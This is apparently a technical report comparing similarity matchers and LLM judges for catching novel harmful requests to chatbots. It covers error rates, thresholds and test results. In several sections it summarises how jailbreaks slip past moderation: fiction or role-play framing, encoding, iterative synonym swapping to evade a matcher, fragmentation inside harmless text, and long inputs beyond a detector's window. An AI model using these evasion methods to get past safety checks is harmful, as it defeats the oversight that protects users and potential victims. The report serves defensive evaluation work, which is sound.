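# Retrieval-based moderation and LLM judges in detecting novel harmful requests

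## What it means to detect a new harmful request

Moderating an AI chat system means checking users' requests to a large language model (LLM), and the model's replies, against rules about harm. Popular services receive far more requests than people could read, so software does most of this checking. Some of it compares each request with stored examples of known harm, and some uses a language model to decide whether the request breaks a written policy. Both approaches work reasonably well on harmful requests that resemble already labelled ones. It is harder to say how well they work on new requests, partly because researchers use "novel" to mean several things.

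### Four forms of one request

*Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, a consumer page from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble and presses the victim to send money quickly. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message of this sort, and the service has already stored a request, labelled harmful, for a message from a grandson who has lost his wallet and needs money tonight.

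The new request could be a near copy that replaces the grandson with a granddaughter and the wallet with a phone. It could be a reworded request, which shares few words with the stored one but still plainly asks for a lie to get money out of a grandparent. It could be a disguised request, in which the user hides the purpose, for example by presenting the message as dialogue for a novel or training material for bank staff, or by writing in a code or another language. Or it could ask for a kind of scam that no stored example covers.

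Fraud provides many examples of that last kind. The FTC (2026) counted more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with $3.5 billion in reported losses. Reports of government imposters rose 40%, partly because of messages demanding payment of overdue road tolls. A request for such a message, even if plainly worded, would be a novel harm for a moderation system whose examples and training data all predate the toll messages.

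Whether a harmful request is new depends on the moderation system as much as on the request. A policy that forbids fraud covers a toll scam message on the day it first appears, whereas a library of grandson scam messages does not. Other harms are more novel, because the people who wrote the policy had not thought of them either.

### Two ways to decide

A similarity matcher classifies a request by how close its embedding is to the embeddings of labelled requests in an example library, which often includes harmless requests too. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. The matcher's designers don't need to state what makes a request harmful. They express their judgement through the labels, and they can change the matcher's behaviour by adding or removing an entry. The granddaughter message should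 fall very close to the grandson message, but the toll message may have no close neighbour.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a request and decides whether it breaks a stated policy. The policy can contain a general rule, such as a ban on helping people deceive others for money. That rule covers the toll message even without an example of it, though the judge may still apply it incorrectly. Many judges in use are guard models, which developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled safety data.

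The two methods overlap more than these descriptions suggest. A guard model also learns from examples, but it doesn't keep them in a form that anyone can look up. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the Chinese security company Sangfor that started from about 200,000 labelled records. A matcher depends on an encoder, the trained language model that produces the embeddings, and what the encoder learned determines which requests count as close. Some systems combine all these parts. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Meta that uses a trained encoder to find the nearest library entries and passes them to a fine-tuned LLM for the verdict. The remaining differences are mostly whether knowledge of past harm is stored in an editable library or in a model's weights, and whether the system uses a written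 rule.

### What studies call "novel"

Ming and colleagues distinguish threats that are novel in form, where a known harm is disguised in an unfamiliar way, from threats that are novel in content, where the harm is new but the wording is ordinary. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. Their six test cases came from live customer traffic that Sangfor's guard model had let through or handled badly. Three were disguises (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation), and three were harms that the model's training had not covered (two kinds of misinformation, and help with gambling).

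The two kinds of novelty can cause opposite errors. Before any update, the guard model caught only 42.6% of the harmful gambling items. On role-play it caught 97.4% of the harmful items but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones, apparently because it treated the role-play itself as a sign of danger. Ming and colleagues chose these two cases because they show opposite errors, so they do not establish a rule, but results from a rival system, AdaptiveGuard, are consistent with them. AdaptiveGuard retrains itself when a detector finds a request that looks anomalous. The detector flagged all three disguises and gambling but missed both kinds of misinformation, whose phrasing looked like ordinary traffic, so detecting unusual-looking requests is a poor way to find new harms.

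Other studies use "novel" more loosely. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models and found that the most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 "novel" prompts. But Young wrote most of the novel prompts by putting familiar harms into professional settings, such as research projects or corporate work, so the lower figure mainly measures how the model handles new disguises. Chen and colleagues built Class-RAG to address "novel" and "emergent" harms. They test its robustness with typing errors, inserted punctuation and similar noise, and its adaptability with datasets from outside the training set, but neither kind of test isolates a new kind of harm.

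*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) comes closer by removing whole risk topics from the training data and then checking whether the guard model still classified prompts on those topics as unsafe. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. This is encouraging for guard models, but the withheld topics came from the same dataset as the rest, so the prompts may share phrasing that requests involving a truly new harm would not.

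### Error rates and thresholds

A false negative is a harmful request that the system lets through, and a false positive is a harmless request that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of all harmful requests that the system lets through, and recall is the share that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that the system flags.

An evaluation needs to report both the share of harmful prompts a system catches and the share of harmless prompts it accepts. The second rate alone can mislead, because a system that flagged nothing would accept every harmless prompt. In Young's tests, the Llama Guard models accepted 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

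Most systems give each request a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. For a matcher, the score is a measure of similarity, and a request above the threshold counts as a match. For a judge, the score can be the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "unsafe". Since the operator chooses the threshold, two systems are comparable only at similar settings.

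The choice of threshold can change how models compare. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares several models by F1, a kind of average of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). On requests, DeepSeek scored 88.5% and Iris Content Guard 88.8%. But with each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris Content Guard 78.6%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly reports that letting a model reason before its verdict raised overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% it cut one fine-tuned safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

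AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how well a score separates harmful from harmless requests without requiring the choice of a single threshold. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves through its whole range. A perfect AUPRC is 1, but the AUPRC of a random score depends on the test set. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that it equals the share of positives, which is 0.5 when half the requests are harmful and 0.09 when there are ten harmless requests for each harmful one. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore weak on the first test set and respectable on the second. A large area also doesn't guarantee good results at the strict threshold that a public service would choose.

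Research on jailbreaks, prompts built to get a model past its safeguards, usually reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that still succeed when a defence is in place. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the published figures actually count goals achieved, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. A one-attempt ASR and a best-of-many ASR are therefore different quantities. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

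ASR also differs from a detector's false negative rate, because a request that passes the detector can still fail later. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a language model swapped synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds to try to bring their similarity to stored attacks below the matcher's threshold. Of these prompts, 16.1% got past the matcher (its false negative rate), 3.3% also got past the LLM-based check behind it, and 1.4% drew a harmful answer from the protected model (the ASR for the whole system).

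### Why rare harm makes false positives costly

Precision depends on how common harm is, and in real traffic it is uncommon. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) works through a case in which 8 of 100 queries are malicious and a detector is right about 90% of the malicious queries and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags about 7 malicious queries and about 9 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the detector's recall is *r* and its false positive rate is *f*, then

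precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

As *p* shrinks, the second term in the denominator takes over, and *f* has to shrink with it to keep precision where it was.

Any specific harm probably appears in far fewer than 8% of requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. Messages from people in distress are different from harmful requests, but these rates give a sense of scale. If a harm appears in 0.05% of a million requests, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 450 of the 500 harmful requests and flags 9,995 harmless ones, about 22 mistakes for every correct flag. For roughly half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

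This problem is hard to see in test sets because they usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. On the role-play test set, the Sangfor guard model scored an F1 of 84.1% while flagging two thirds of the harmless items. Its F1 could be that high only because about two thirds of the test set was harmful, a share implied by the model's error rates. In traffic that is 8% harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%.

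Operators therefore aim for very low false-positive rates. *Reasoning's Razor* puts the usual requirement below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of real use, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version.

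This arrangement works least well on new harms. A new scam may account for only a handful of requests in millions, and a threshold loose enough to catch it will also catch many other requests, some of them with similar wording. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than they use it for scams. Someone who pastes in a suspicious text to ask whether it is genuine may submit almost the same words as the person who wrote it.

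### Checking the request, the reply or both

Moderation can check the request before the model answers, the reply, or both together. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in writing before they answer, adds the reasoning text as a third thing to check. Checking replies helps catch disguised requests. If someone posing as a novelist receives a convincing message from a grandson in need, the reply contains a usable scam even though the request was framed as fiction. But a real novelist would receive the same text, so the reply alone cannot distinguish the two.

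Reading a request and its reply together helps against attackers who spread the harm across both. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that checked requests and replies separately with one that read each reply together with its request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the second. The second rate is about half the first, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

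This report mainly covers requests because the example libraries a matcher needs consist largely of them, and because checking a request can stop harm before the model writes anything.

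## Matching a request against stored examples

The operators of a similarity matcher first collect and label examples, compute an embedding for each one and store the embeddings in a searchable index. When a request arrives, the matcher embeds it with the same encoder, finds the *k* closest entries and applies a decision rule. Any of these steps can introduce errors, but the errors that matter most for disguised and novel harms come from the embeddings.

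### Building and searching the library

Operators can draw examples from public datasets, past incidents and red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built their library from a public dataset of attack prompts. They started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe and removed duplicate, very short and malformed prompts. They then ran two guard models on the rest and kept each prompt that at least one model also classified as unsafe. This left 13,811 entries, all harmful. A matcher may therefore depend on a guard model for its labels even if it never calls one while running.

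Other libraries include harmless texts. *A Neighborhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* (Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues, 2022) used 159,571 English Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them abusive. *GuardrailAgent* keeps separate stores for attack prompts, descriptions of attack strategies, and the kinds of reply that successful attacks produce.

The encoder splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token and combines these into one vector for the whole text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that averages the token vectors into one vector of 384 numbers and rescales it to length 1. The index stores this vector with the text and its label.

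Searching the index takes little work for a modern processor. Alanova and colleagues' embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, so comparing a request with every entry takes about 14 million multiplications. Very large libraries can use approximate search, which skips most entries and occasionally misses the closest one. Sarwar and colleagues don't expect labelled collections of abuse to grow beyond millions of entries, because labelling is expensive and can harm the people who do it.

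Some systems also clean up a request before embedding it. Ahmed and colleagues' system detects text in a common computer encoding and decodes it. In a test, the system caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts with this step and only 7% without it.

### Cosine similarity and three decision rules

Most matchers measure closeness by cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

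The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product.

The simplest decision rule compares a request with every harmful entry and flags the request if the highest similarity is at least a threshold τ. Alanova and colleagues use this rule. *GuardrailAgent* uses a variant that bases the score on the three most similar attack prompts.

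A weighted vote uses entries of both kinds. The matcher takes the *k* nearest entries, whatever their labels, and lets each one vote with a weight equal to its similarity. The score is the harmful neighbours' share of the total weight:

vote = (sum of similarities to harmful neighbours) / (sum of similarities to all *k* neighbours).

The matcher flags the request if this share exceeds a limit, such as one half.

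A difference rule subtracts the request's similarity to the nearest harmless entry from its similarity to the nearest harmful one. A positive result means the request is closer to a harmful entry than to any harmless one. The operator can require a margin above zero to reduce false positives.

Because the threshold rule uses a maximum, adding a harmful entry can raise a request's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a growing library therefore catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. In Alanova and colleagues' test on English prompts, the matcher caught 94.8% of harmful prompts and flagged 63.2% of harmless ones with a quarter of the library. With the whole library, it caught 98.1% and flagged 80.1%. Under the vote and the difference rule, harmless entries can lower a score if the library contains relevant ones.

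A similarity threshold set for one encoder doesn't transfer to another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated. Most encoders gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave them 0.6 to 1. A threshold of 0.75 could therefore be fairly strict with one encoder and useless with another.

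### An example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the rules work. Suppose the library has one harmful entry, a request for ways to kill a person, at (1, 0), and one harmless entry, a question about closing a frozen program, at (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1.

A programmer asks "How can I kill a Python process?", and the encoder places the question at (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the harmful entry is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. Its similarity to the harmless entry is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Someone else wants help killing a person but presents the request as a technical question, and the encoder places it at (0.28, 0.96).

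| Request | Similarity to harmful entry | Similarity to harmless entry | Threshold rule (τ = 0.75) | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python question | 0.80 | 0.96 | Flagged, wrongly | −0.16, cleared |
| Disguised request | 0.28 | 0.94 | Missed | −0.66, missed |

The threshold rule misclassifies both requests. The difference rule correctly allows the Python question, because it is closer to the harmless entry, but still misses the disguised request. A weighted vote with *k* = 2 gives the same verdicts as the difference rule, with harmful shares of 45% for the Python question and 23% for the disguised request.

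Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the disguised request scores lower than the Python question under all three rules. Any threshold that catches the disguised request also flags the Python question. The operator would need either an encoder that places the two requests differently or a library entry close to the disguised one.

### Why closeness follows topic more than purpose

The positions in this example are invented, but research on embeddings gives reasons to expect similar ones in practice. Developers train most encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or two sentences with the same literal meaning. Training moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this training mainly rewards shared words and topics. A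 request for a scam message and a request for help in recognizing one could both match the same web page about scams, so training on such pairs would do little to separate them.

Sun and colleagues also compared leading encoders with a simple method based on which words a text contains. The encoders were far better on standard classification tasks but only slightly better on seven datasets that tested implied meaning, a speaker's attitude and social meaning. These tests don't measure harmful purpose directly, but understanding a disguised request also requires inferring something the writer has not stated.

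Scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) reports that a paper's nearest neighbours matched its broad sub-field 45–52% of the time and its more specific research agenda 15–21% of the time, with similar agenda figures for four independently trained models. Part of the gap is expected, since a narrower category is harder to match by chance. But the paper's explanation, which also applies to moderation, is that an agenda depends on a combination of details that the text does not always state, while the topic is evident throughout.

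*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves that if each document is a mixture of topics, its embedding lies among the topics' central points. Under this model, adding harmless material on another topic to a harmful request would move its embedding away from the harmful examples. Real requests may not fit the model, but Ahmed and colleagues found something similar in their tests. They used 60 harmful prompts that an attack method had broken up and placed inside harmless-looking structures. A classifier trained on embeddings caught none of them at its default threshold, although it caught all 60 prompts in another set that left the harmful instruction intact and added meaningless characters.

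Encoders have a more specific weakness in handling negation. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to the negation, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. The problem is usually less severe than this example suggests. Among pairs that people had rated as very similar, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time, but among pairs rated as roughly similar, the result was close to even. A matcher could therefore easily confuse a request for a message persuading a grandmother to send money with a request for one telling her not to.

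Long inputs cause two problems. If the encoder averages token vectors, a harmful passage of 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 contributes only 2% of the average, although the vectors of the surrounding tokens may also partly reflect it. Encoders also have a maximum input length, and text beyond it may never reach the matcher. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which attackers spread instructions across a long input. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, missed all of these attacks, and the paper's explanation is that such detectors often read only 512 tokens at a time. Prompt Guard 2 is not a matcher, but a matcher whose encoder has a similar limit would have the same weakness. Operators can split a long text and match each piece separately, but this requires more comparisons and creates more chances of a false positive.

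Prompts in other widely spoken languages are less of a problem than one might expect. Alanova and colleagues compared prompts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic with their English library, using an encoder trained on many languages. They produced the non-English prompts by machine translation, so the test doesn't cover slang or culture-specific harms. The table gives recall with the false positive rate held to about 1%.

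| Test prompts | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the library | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Attacks that mostly follow known templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, a set of varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad set of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered recall somewhat on three of the four sets, but the choice of test set affected recall far more. The top row doesn't fit well with Alanova and colleagues' conclusion that matching works on templated attacks and fails on varied ones. They describe the prompts in that row as fairly uniform too, and the library came from the same dataset, yet the matcher caught only about a quarter of them.

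This is probably because many harmless prompts in the library's own dataset were close to harmful entries, so the threshold had to be high enough to exclude them. Keeping English false positives near 1% took a threshold of 0.79 on that dataset, compared with 0.60 on the templated attacks. A matcher's recall therefore depends on the harmless traffic as well as on the attacks.

### Learning how to use the embeddings

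Cosine similarity gives no special weight to the dimensions that help with a particular task. To handle negation, Cao kept the encoder unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. This improved results substantially, which suggests that the embeddings contained information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity largely ignored. Embeddings may also contain some information about harmful purpose that cosine similarity largely ignores, and training a classifier on labelled embeddings is one way to test this.

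Logistic regression is the simplest such classifier. It multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*)).

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on the same embeddings. Logistic regression had a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 93.6%. A vote among the five nearest neighbours had a recall of 86.0% and a precision of 96.3%. The best method, which combines many small decision trees, had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2%. All seven used the same cut-off of 0.25, which may explain part of the difference between the vote and the others.

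These results are probably too favourable. The harmful training prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so a classifier could do well partly by learning to tell the collections apart. Logistic regression flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, many times the rate a public service would accept. Ahmed and colleagues' other figures also contradict their report that a much lower threshold of 0.03 caught all 60 prompts hidden in harmless structures without flagging any harmless ones. The best classifier's precision implies that about one harmless prompt in 20 scored above 0.25, and most of the hidden prompts reportedly scored below 0.03.

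Similar caution applies to other published scores. Neves and colleagues cite a study by NVIDIA researchers in which a random forest (another method based on decision trees) trained on embeddings reached an F1 of 0.96 on a collection of jailbreaks. They also cite work showing that the usual split of each dataset into training and test parts can inflate a detector's results by up to 8.4 points, compared with testing on a dataset left out of training entirely.

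Some researchers have tried keeping the neighbours and training a classifier to use them. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2024) introduced LaGoNN, which finds the nearest training example and appends its label and distance to the new text. For example, "So good!" might become "So good!" followed by "positive 1.5". LaGoNN then embeds the extended text and passes the embedding to a classifier. Bates and Gurevych also tried appending the neighbour's full text, but the results were often unstable and poor.

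The researchers tested LaGoNN on several moderation datasets, with training sets that grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. The table shows results on a dataset of toxic comments after training on 1,000 examples. Scores are average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, multiplied by 100.

| Method | 2% of training examples toxic | 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of three nearest neighbours | 8.7 | 24.3 |
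| Classifier on embeddings from a lightly fine-tuned encoder | 16.3 | 46.1 |
| The same with LaGoNN | 17.1 | 48.1 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings from an unmodified encoder | 30.1 | 40.2 |
| Fully fine-tuned language model (RoBERTa) | 33.8 | 54.1 |

Appending the neighbour helped a little, but the bigger result is that the plain vote did badly. The measure partly explains this, since an unweighted vote of three neighbours can produce only four scores and so ranks texts coarsely. The vote also needs toxic examples near each toxic comment, and the 2% training set contained only about 20. Bates and Gurevych fine-tuned the encoder for the vote and for LaGoNN on only the first 100 examples, about two of them toxic, which may explain why the unmodified encoder did better in that column.

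Sarwar and colleagues' system, kNN+, retrieves ten neighbours from the English library with an ordinary encoder. A second model, trained to predict whether two texts should have the same label, then compares the comment with each neighbour. The system combines the ten comparisons into a verdict, weighting some neighbours more than others. The second model has learned during training to tell abusive text from neutral text, so the system doesn't use the neighbours' labels at this step.

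On Spanish, Italian and Turkish comments, a simple majority vote of the neighbours had F1 scores of 44.7, 48.5 and 66.0. Weighting the votes by similarity made almost no difference for Spanish and lowered the scores to 38.3 for Italian and 52.1 for Turkish. The best version of kNN+ scored 61.2, 61.1 and 85.0. These gains are large, but the exact figures are uncertain because each test set had only 500 or 600 comments, about 15% of them abusive. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the weakness of the simple vote to the encoder, which was trained to recognise similar meanings and did not learn to separate abusive from neutral comments.

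That version of kNN+ processes the comment and each neighbour together, so it is more like a small judge that uses examples than like a matcher. It must also run the second model ten times per comment. Another version needs less computation because it embeds the two texts separately, which allows the library's embeddings to be computed in advance, but it scored 1.6 to 3.4 points lower. Both versions were tested on abusive comments, where the harm is often visible in the wording, and they may do less well on requests whose harm lies in their purpose.

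### Does matching reliably catch paraphrases?

Advocates of matching often say its main advantage over keyword filters is that it tolerates rewording. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) say that matching detects paraphrased attacks, works across languages and has "low false negative rates for variations of known jailbreak techniques". They don't support this with measurements on paraphrases. They tested each model with 74 elaborate attack prompts, and about 25–30% of attacks still succeeded against the larger models when a matcher was in place. A defence in which an LLM checked the reply did better. But the experiment mixed many kinds of attack and counted harmful replies, so it doesn't show how often the matcher recognized a paraphrase.

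The claim is partly right. Encoders learn from paraphrases, and a reworded request that keeps its topic should usually stay fairly close to the original. The results on translated template attacks, which change every word but keep the meaning, support this. But the filter catches a paraphrase only if it scores above a threshold that the operator has set high enough to let harmless requests on the same topic through. On three of Alanova and colleagues' four test sets, most of the harmful prompts scored below such a threshold.

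Results without a false positive rate can therefore mislead. Alanova and colleagues report that their matcher cut successful jailbreaks by an average of 96% on prompts from the library's own dataset and 19% on Aegis 2.0. Their counts for one Russian test imply that only 8 of 500 harmful prompts got past the matcher, but at the strict threshold it caught 22% of the Russian prompts, so the 96% must come from a much looser setting.

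Deliberate rewording is harder to catch than casual rewording, because an attacker can keep trying until the similarity score drops. In *GuardrailAgent*'s test, swapping synonyms got some prompts past the matcher. Matching therefore doesn't reliably catch reworded requests. It can catch casual rewording where harmless traffic looks different from the attacks, but it is much weaker where the two share a topic or where someone is trying to avoid a match.

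### Speed, cost and traceable decisions

Matching remains attractive because it is fast and needs little computing power. Ahmed and colleagues' encoder has 33 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model, and took 35 milliseconds per request on a modest graphics processor. With all overheads, their nearest-neighbour version averaged 89 milliseconds and their logistic regression version averaged 53, though one request in a hundred took logistic regression more than 326 milliseconds. They report 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, but comparisons depend heavily on the hardware.

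The advantage is larger when a system can process many texts at once. On a powerful processor, Bates and Gurevych's logistic regression on embeddings took 22.9 seconds to train on 1,000 examples and classify 51,000 more, less than half a millisecond per text. The small encoder can also run on an operator's own machines, so users' requests don't have to go to an outside moderation service.

A plain matcher's decisions are also easy to trace. If it flags the Python question, a reviewer can look up the entry that caused the match and see that it concerns killing a person. The reviewer can't tell from the entry why the encoder placed the two texts close together, but can see where to intervene. Under the difference rule or a vote, storing a few harmless programming questions may correct the error without retraining.

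Verdicts from trained classifiers are harder to explain. Logistic regression bases its verdict on 384 weights, none of which corresponds to a stored example or to a property that a person could name. Verdicts from kNN+ are easier to explain because its weights show which neighbour had the most influence, and that neighbour may have a specific label such as "threat" or "insult". Sarwar and colleagues left the question of whether people find such explanations useful to later work.

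## Judging a request against a written policy

An LLM judge's errors come from what the policy covers and from how the model reads the policy and the request. The judge has no example library, so a missing example can't cause a false negative.

### From policy to verdict

Suppose a policy forbids helping users deceive people for money, and a user asks for a text message that looks like a demand from a toll agency. The operator's software combines the policy and the request into a prompt for an LLM judge. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, describes this setup for OpenAI's judge of the same name. The policy becomes the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for the operator, and an added instruction tells the judge to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

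A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. If the verdict words are "unsafe" and "safe", with logits *z*ᵤ and *z*ₛ, the software can compute a score from those two alone:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*ᵤ − *z*ₛ)).

With logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.88. A system would flag the toll request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.95. The formula has the same form as logistic regression on embeddings, but a whole language model produces the exponent.

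Ideally, 88% of the requests that a guard model scores at 0.88 would be harmful. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models against this ideal by measuring the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, the gap was 4 to 8 points on four sets of ordinary prompts but 40 to 49 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. A threshold that works on familiar traffic may therefore work badly after the operator writes a new policy.

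Some judges return only a one-word verdict, without a score. Pham and colleagues could not measure this gap for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' interfaces did not return the probabilities. Without a score, an operator has no threshold to adjust and has to reword the policy to make the judge stricter or more lenient.

A judge can also fail to return a verdict. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the test cases, and Young saw some guard models answer the harmful request instead of classifying it. The operator has to decide in advance how to treat such cases. Mozilla.ai's software for one of NVIDIA's guard models, described in *Nemotron Content Safety*, counts a missing verdict as unsafe, which prevents some false negatives but adds false positives.

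### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemma 4, with a policy in its prompt. The operator can change the rules by editing the prompt.

Guard models are usually smaller and specialize in particular categories of harm. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard models, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron model, which covers 22 categories and classifies the request and the reply separately. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes the recent three-billion-parameter Shieldstral as better than models up to seven times its size.

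Fine-tuning lets a small model give quick verdicts, but it can also limit the model to the categories it learned. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of how closely models follow the policy they receive. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777, Zentropi's own CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045. Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells one of the leading models, so the order at the top means little, but Llama Guard 4 is too far behind for this conflict of interest to explain its score.

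Reasoning judges, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, write out an analysis before giving a verdict. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy. The developer supplies the policy with each request and can read the analysis to see how the model reached its verdict.

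A judge's written analysis explains its decision less reliably than the nearest entry explains a matcher's. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they received.

Several models from 2026 fall between these kinds. Capital One's AdaGuard decides for each policy whether to write out its reasoning. Others replace written reasoning with a few steps of internal computation. "Decision models" accept a custom policy but generate no text. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a model that checks a text against many policies in one pass, with software reading the answers directly from the model's processing of the input. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing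 Open Safety Models*, describe a similar model with 1.7 billion parameters that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category.

### How a rule can cover an unfamiliar harm

OpenAI points out that a conventional classifier is trained on labeled examples without the policy that people used to label them. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If every fraud example involves a relative in trouble, the classifier may learn to detect mentions of relatives and emergencies instead of deception.

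A judge receives the rule itself, so it can identify the toll message as a deception for money without needing an earlier example of a toll scam. It can work out that the message claims to come from an agency, that the sender is not the agency, and that the recipient would pay because of the false claim.

The argument requires a rule broad enough to cover the case, a request that reveals its purpose, and some knowledge of the world, such as what a toll agency is and why people pay it. The judge's training data may have included accounts of toll scams, so a harm missing from an example library is not necessarily new to the judge.

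OpenAI recommends reasoning judges for emerging or changing harms, and for cases where developers have too few examples to train a classifier. It can change the policy for its own judge, Safety Reasoner, faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them later. But it says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A judge's advantage should therefore be greatest soon after a harm appears, when few examples exist.

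### Tests on unseen policies and categories

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested judges on requests paired with unfamiliar policies. They took categories of harm from publicly available safety datasets, held out 20 from AdaGuard's training, and then used a language model to turn each category into several written policies. In the test, each judge received a request with a list of policies and had to decide whether the request violated any of them. The table compares F1 scores on five established benchmarks with scores on the 20 held-out categories, and gives the average time per request.

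| Judge | Established benchmarks | Held-out categories | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.8 | 73.7 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 77.5 | 1.44 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 91.2 | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning effort | 82.8 | 77.7 | 62.97 |
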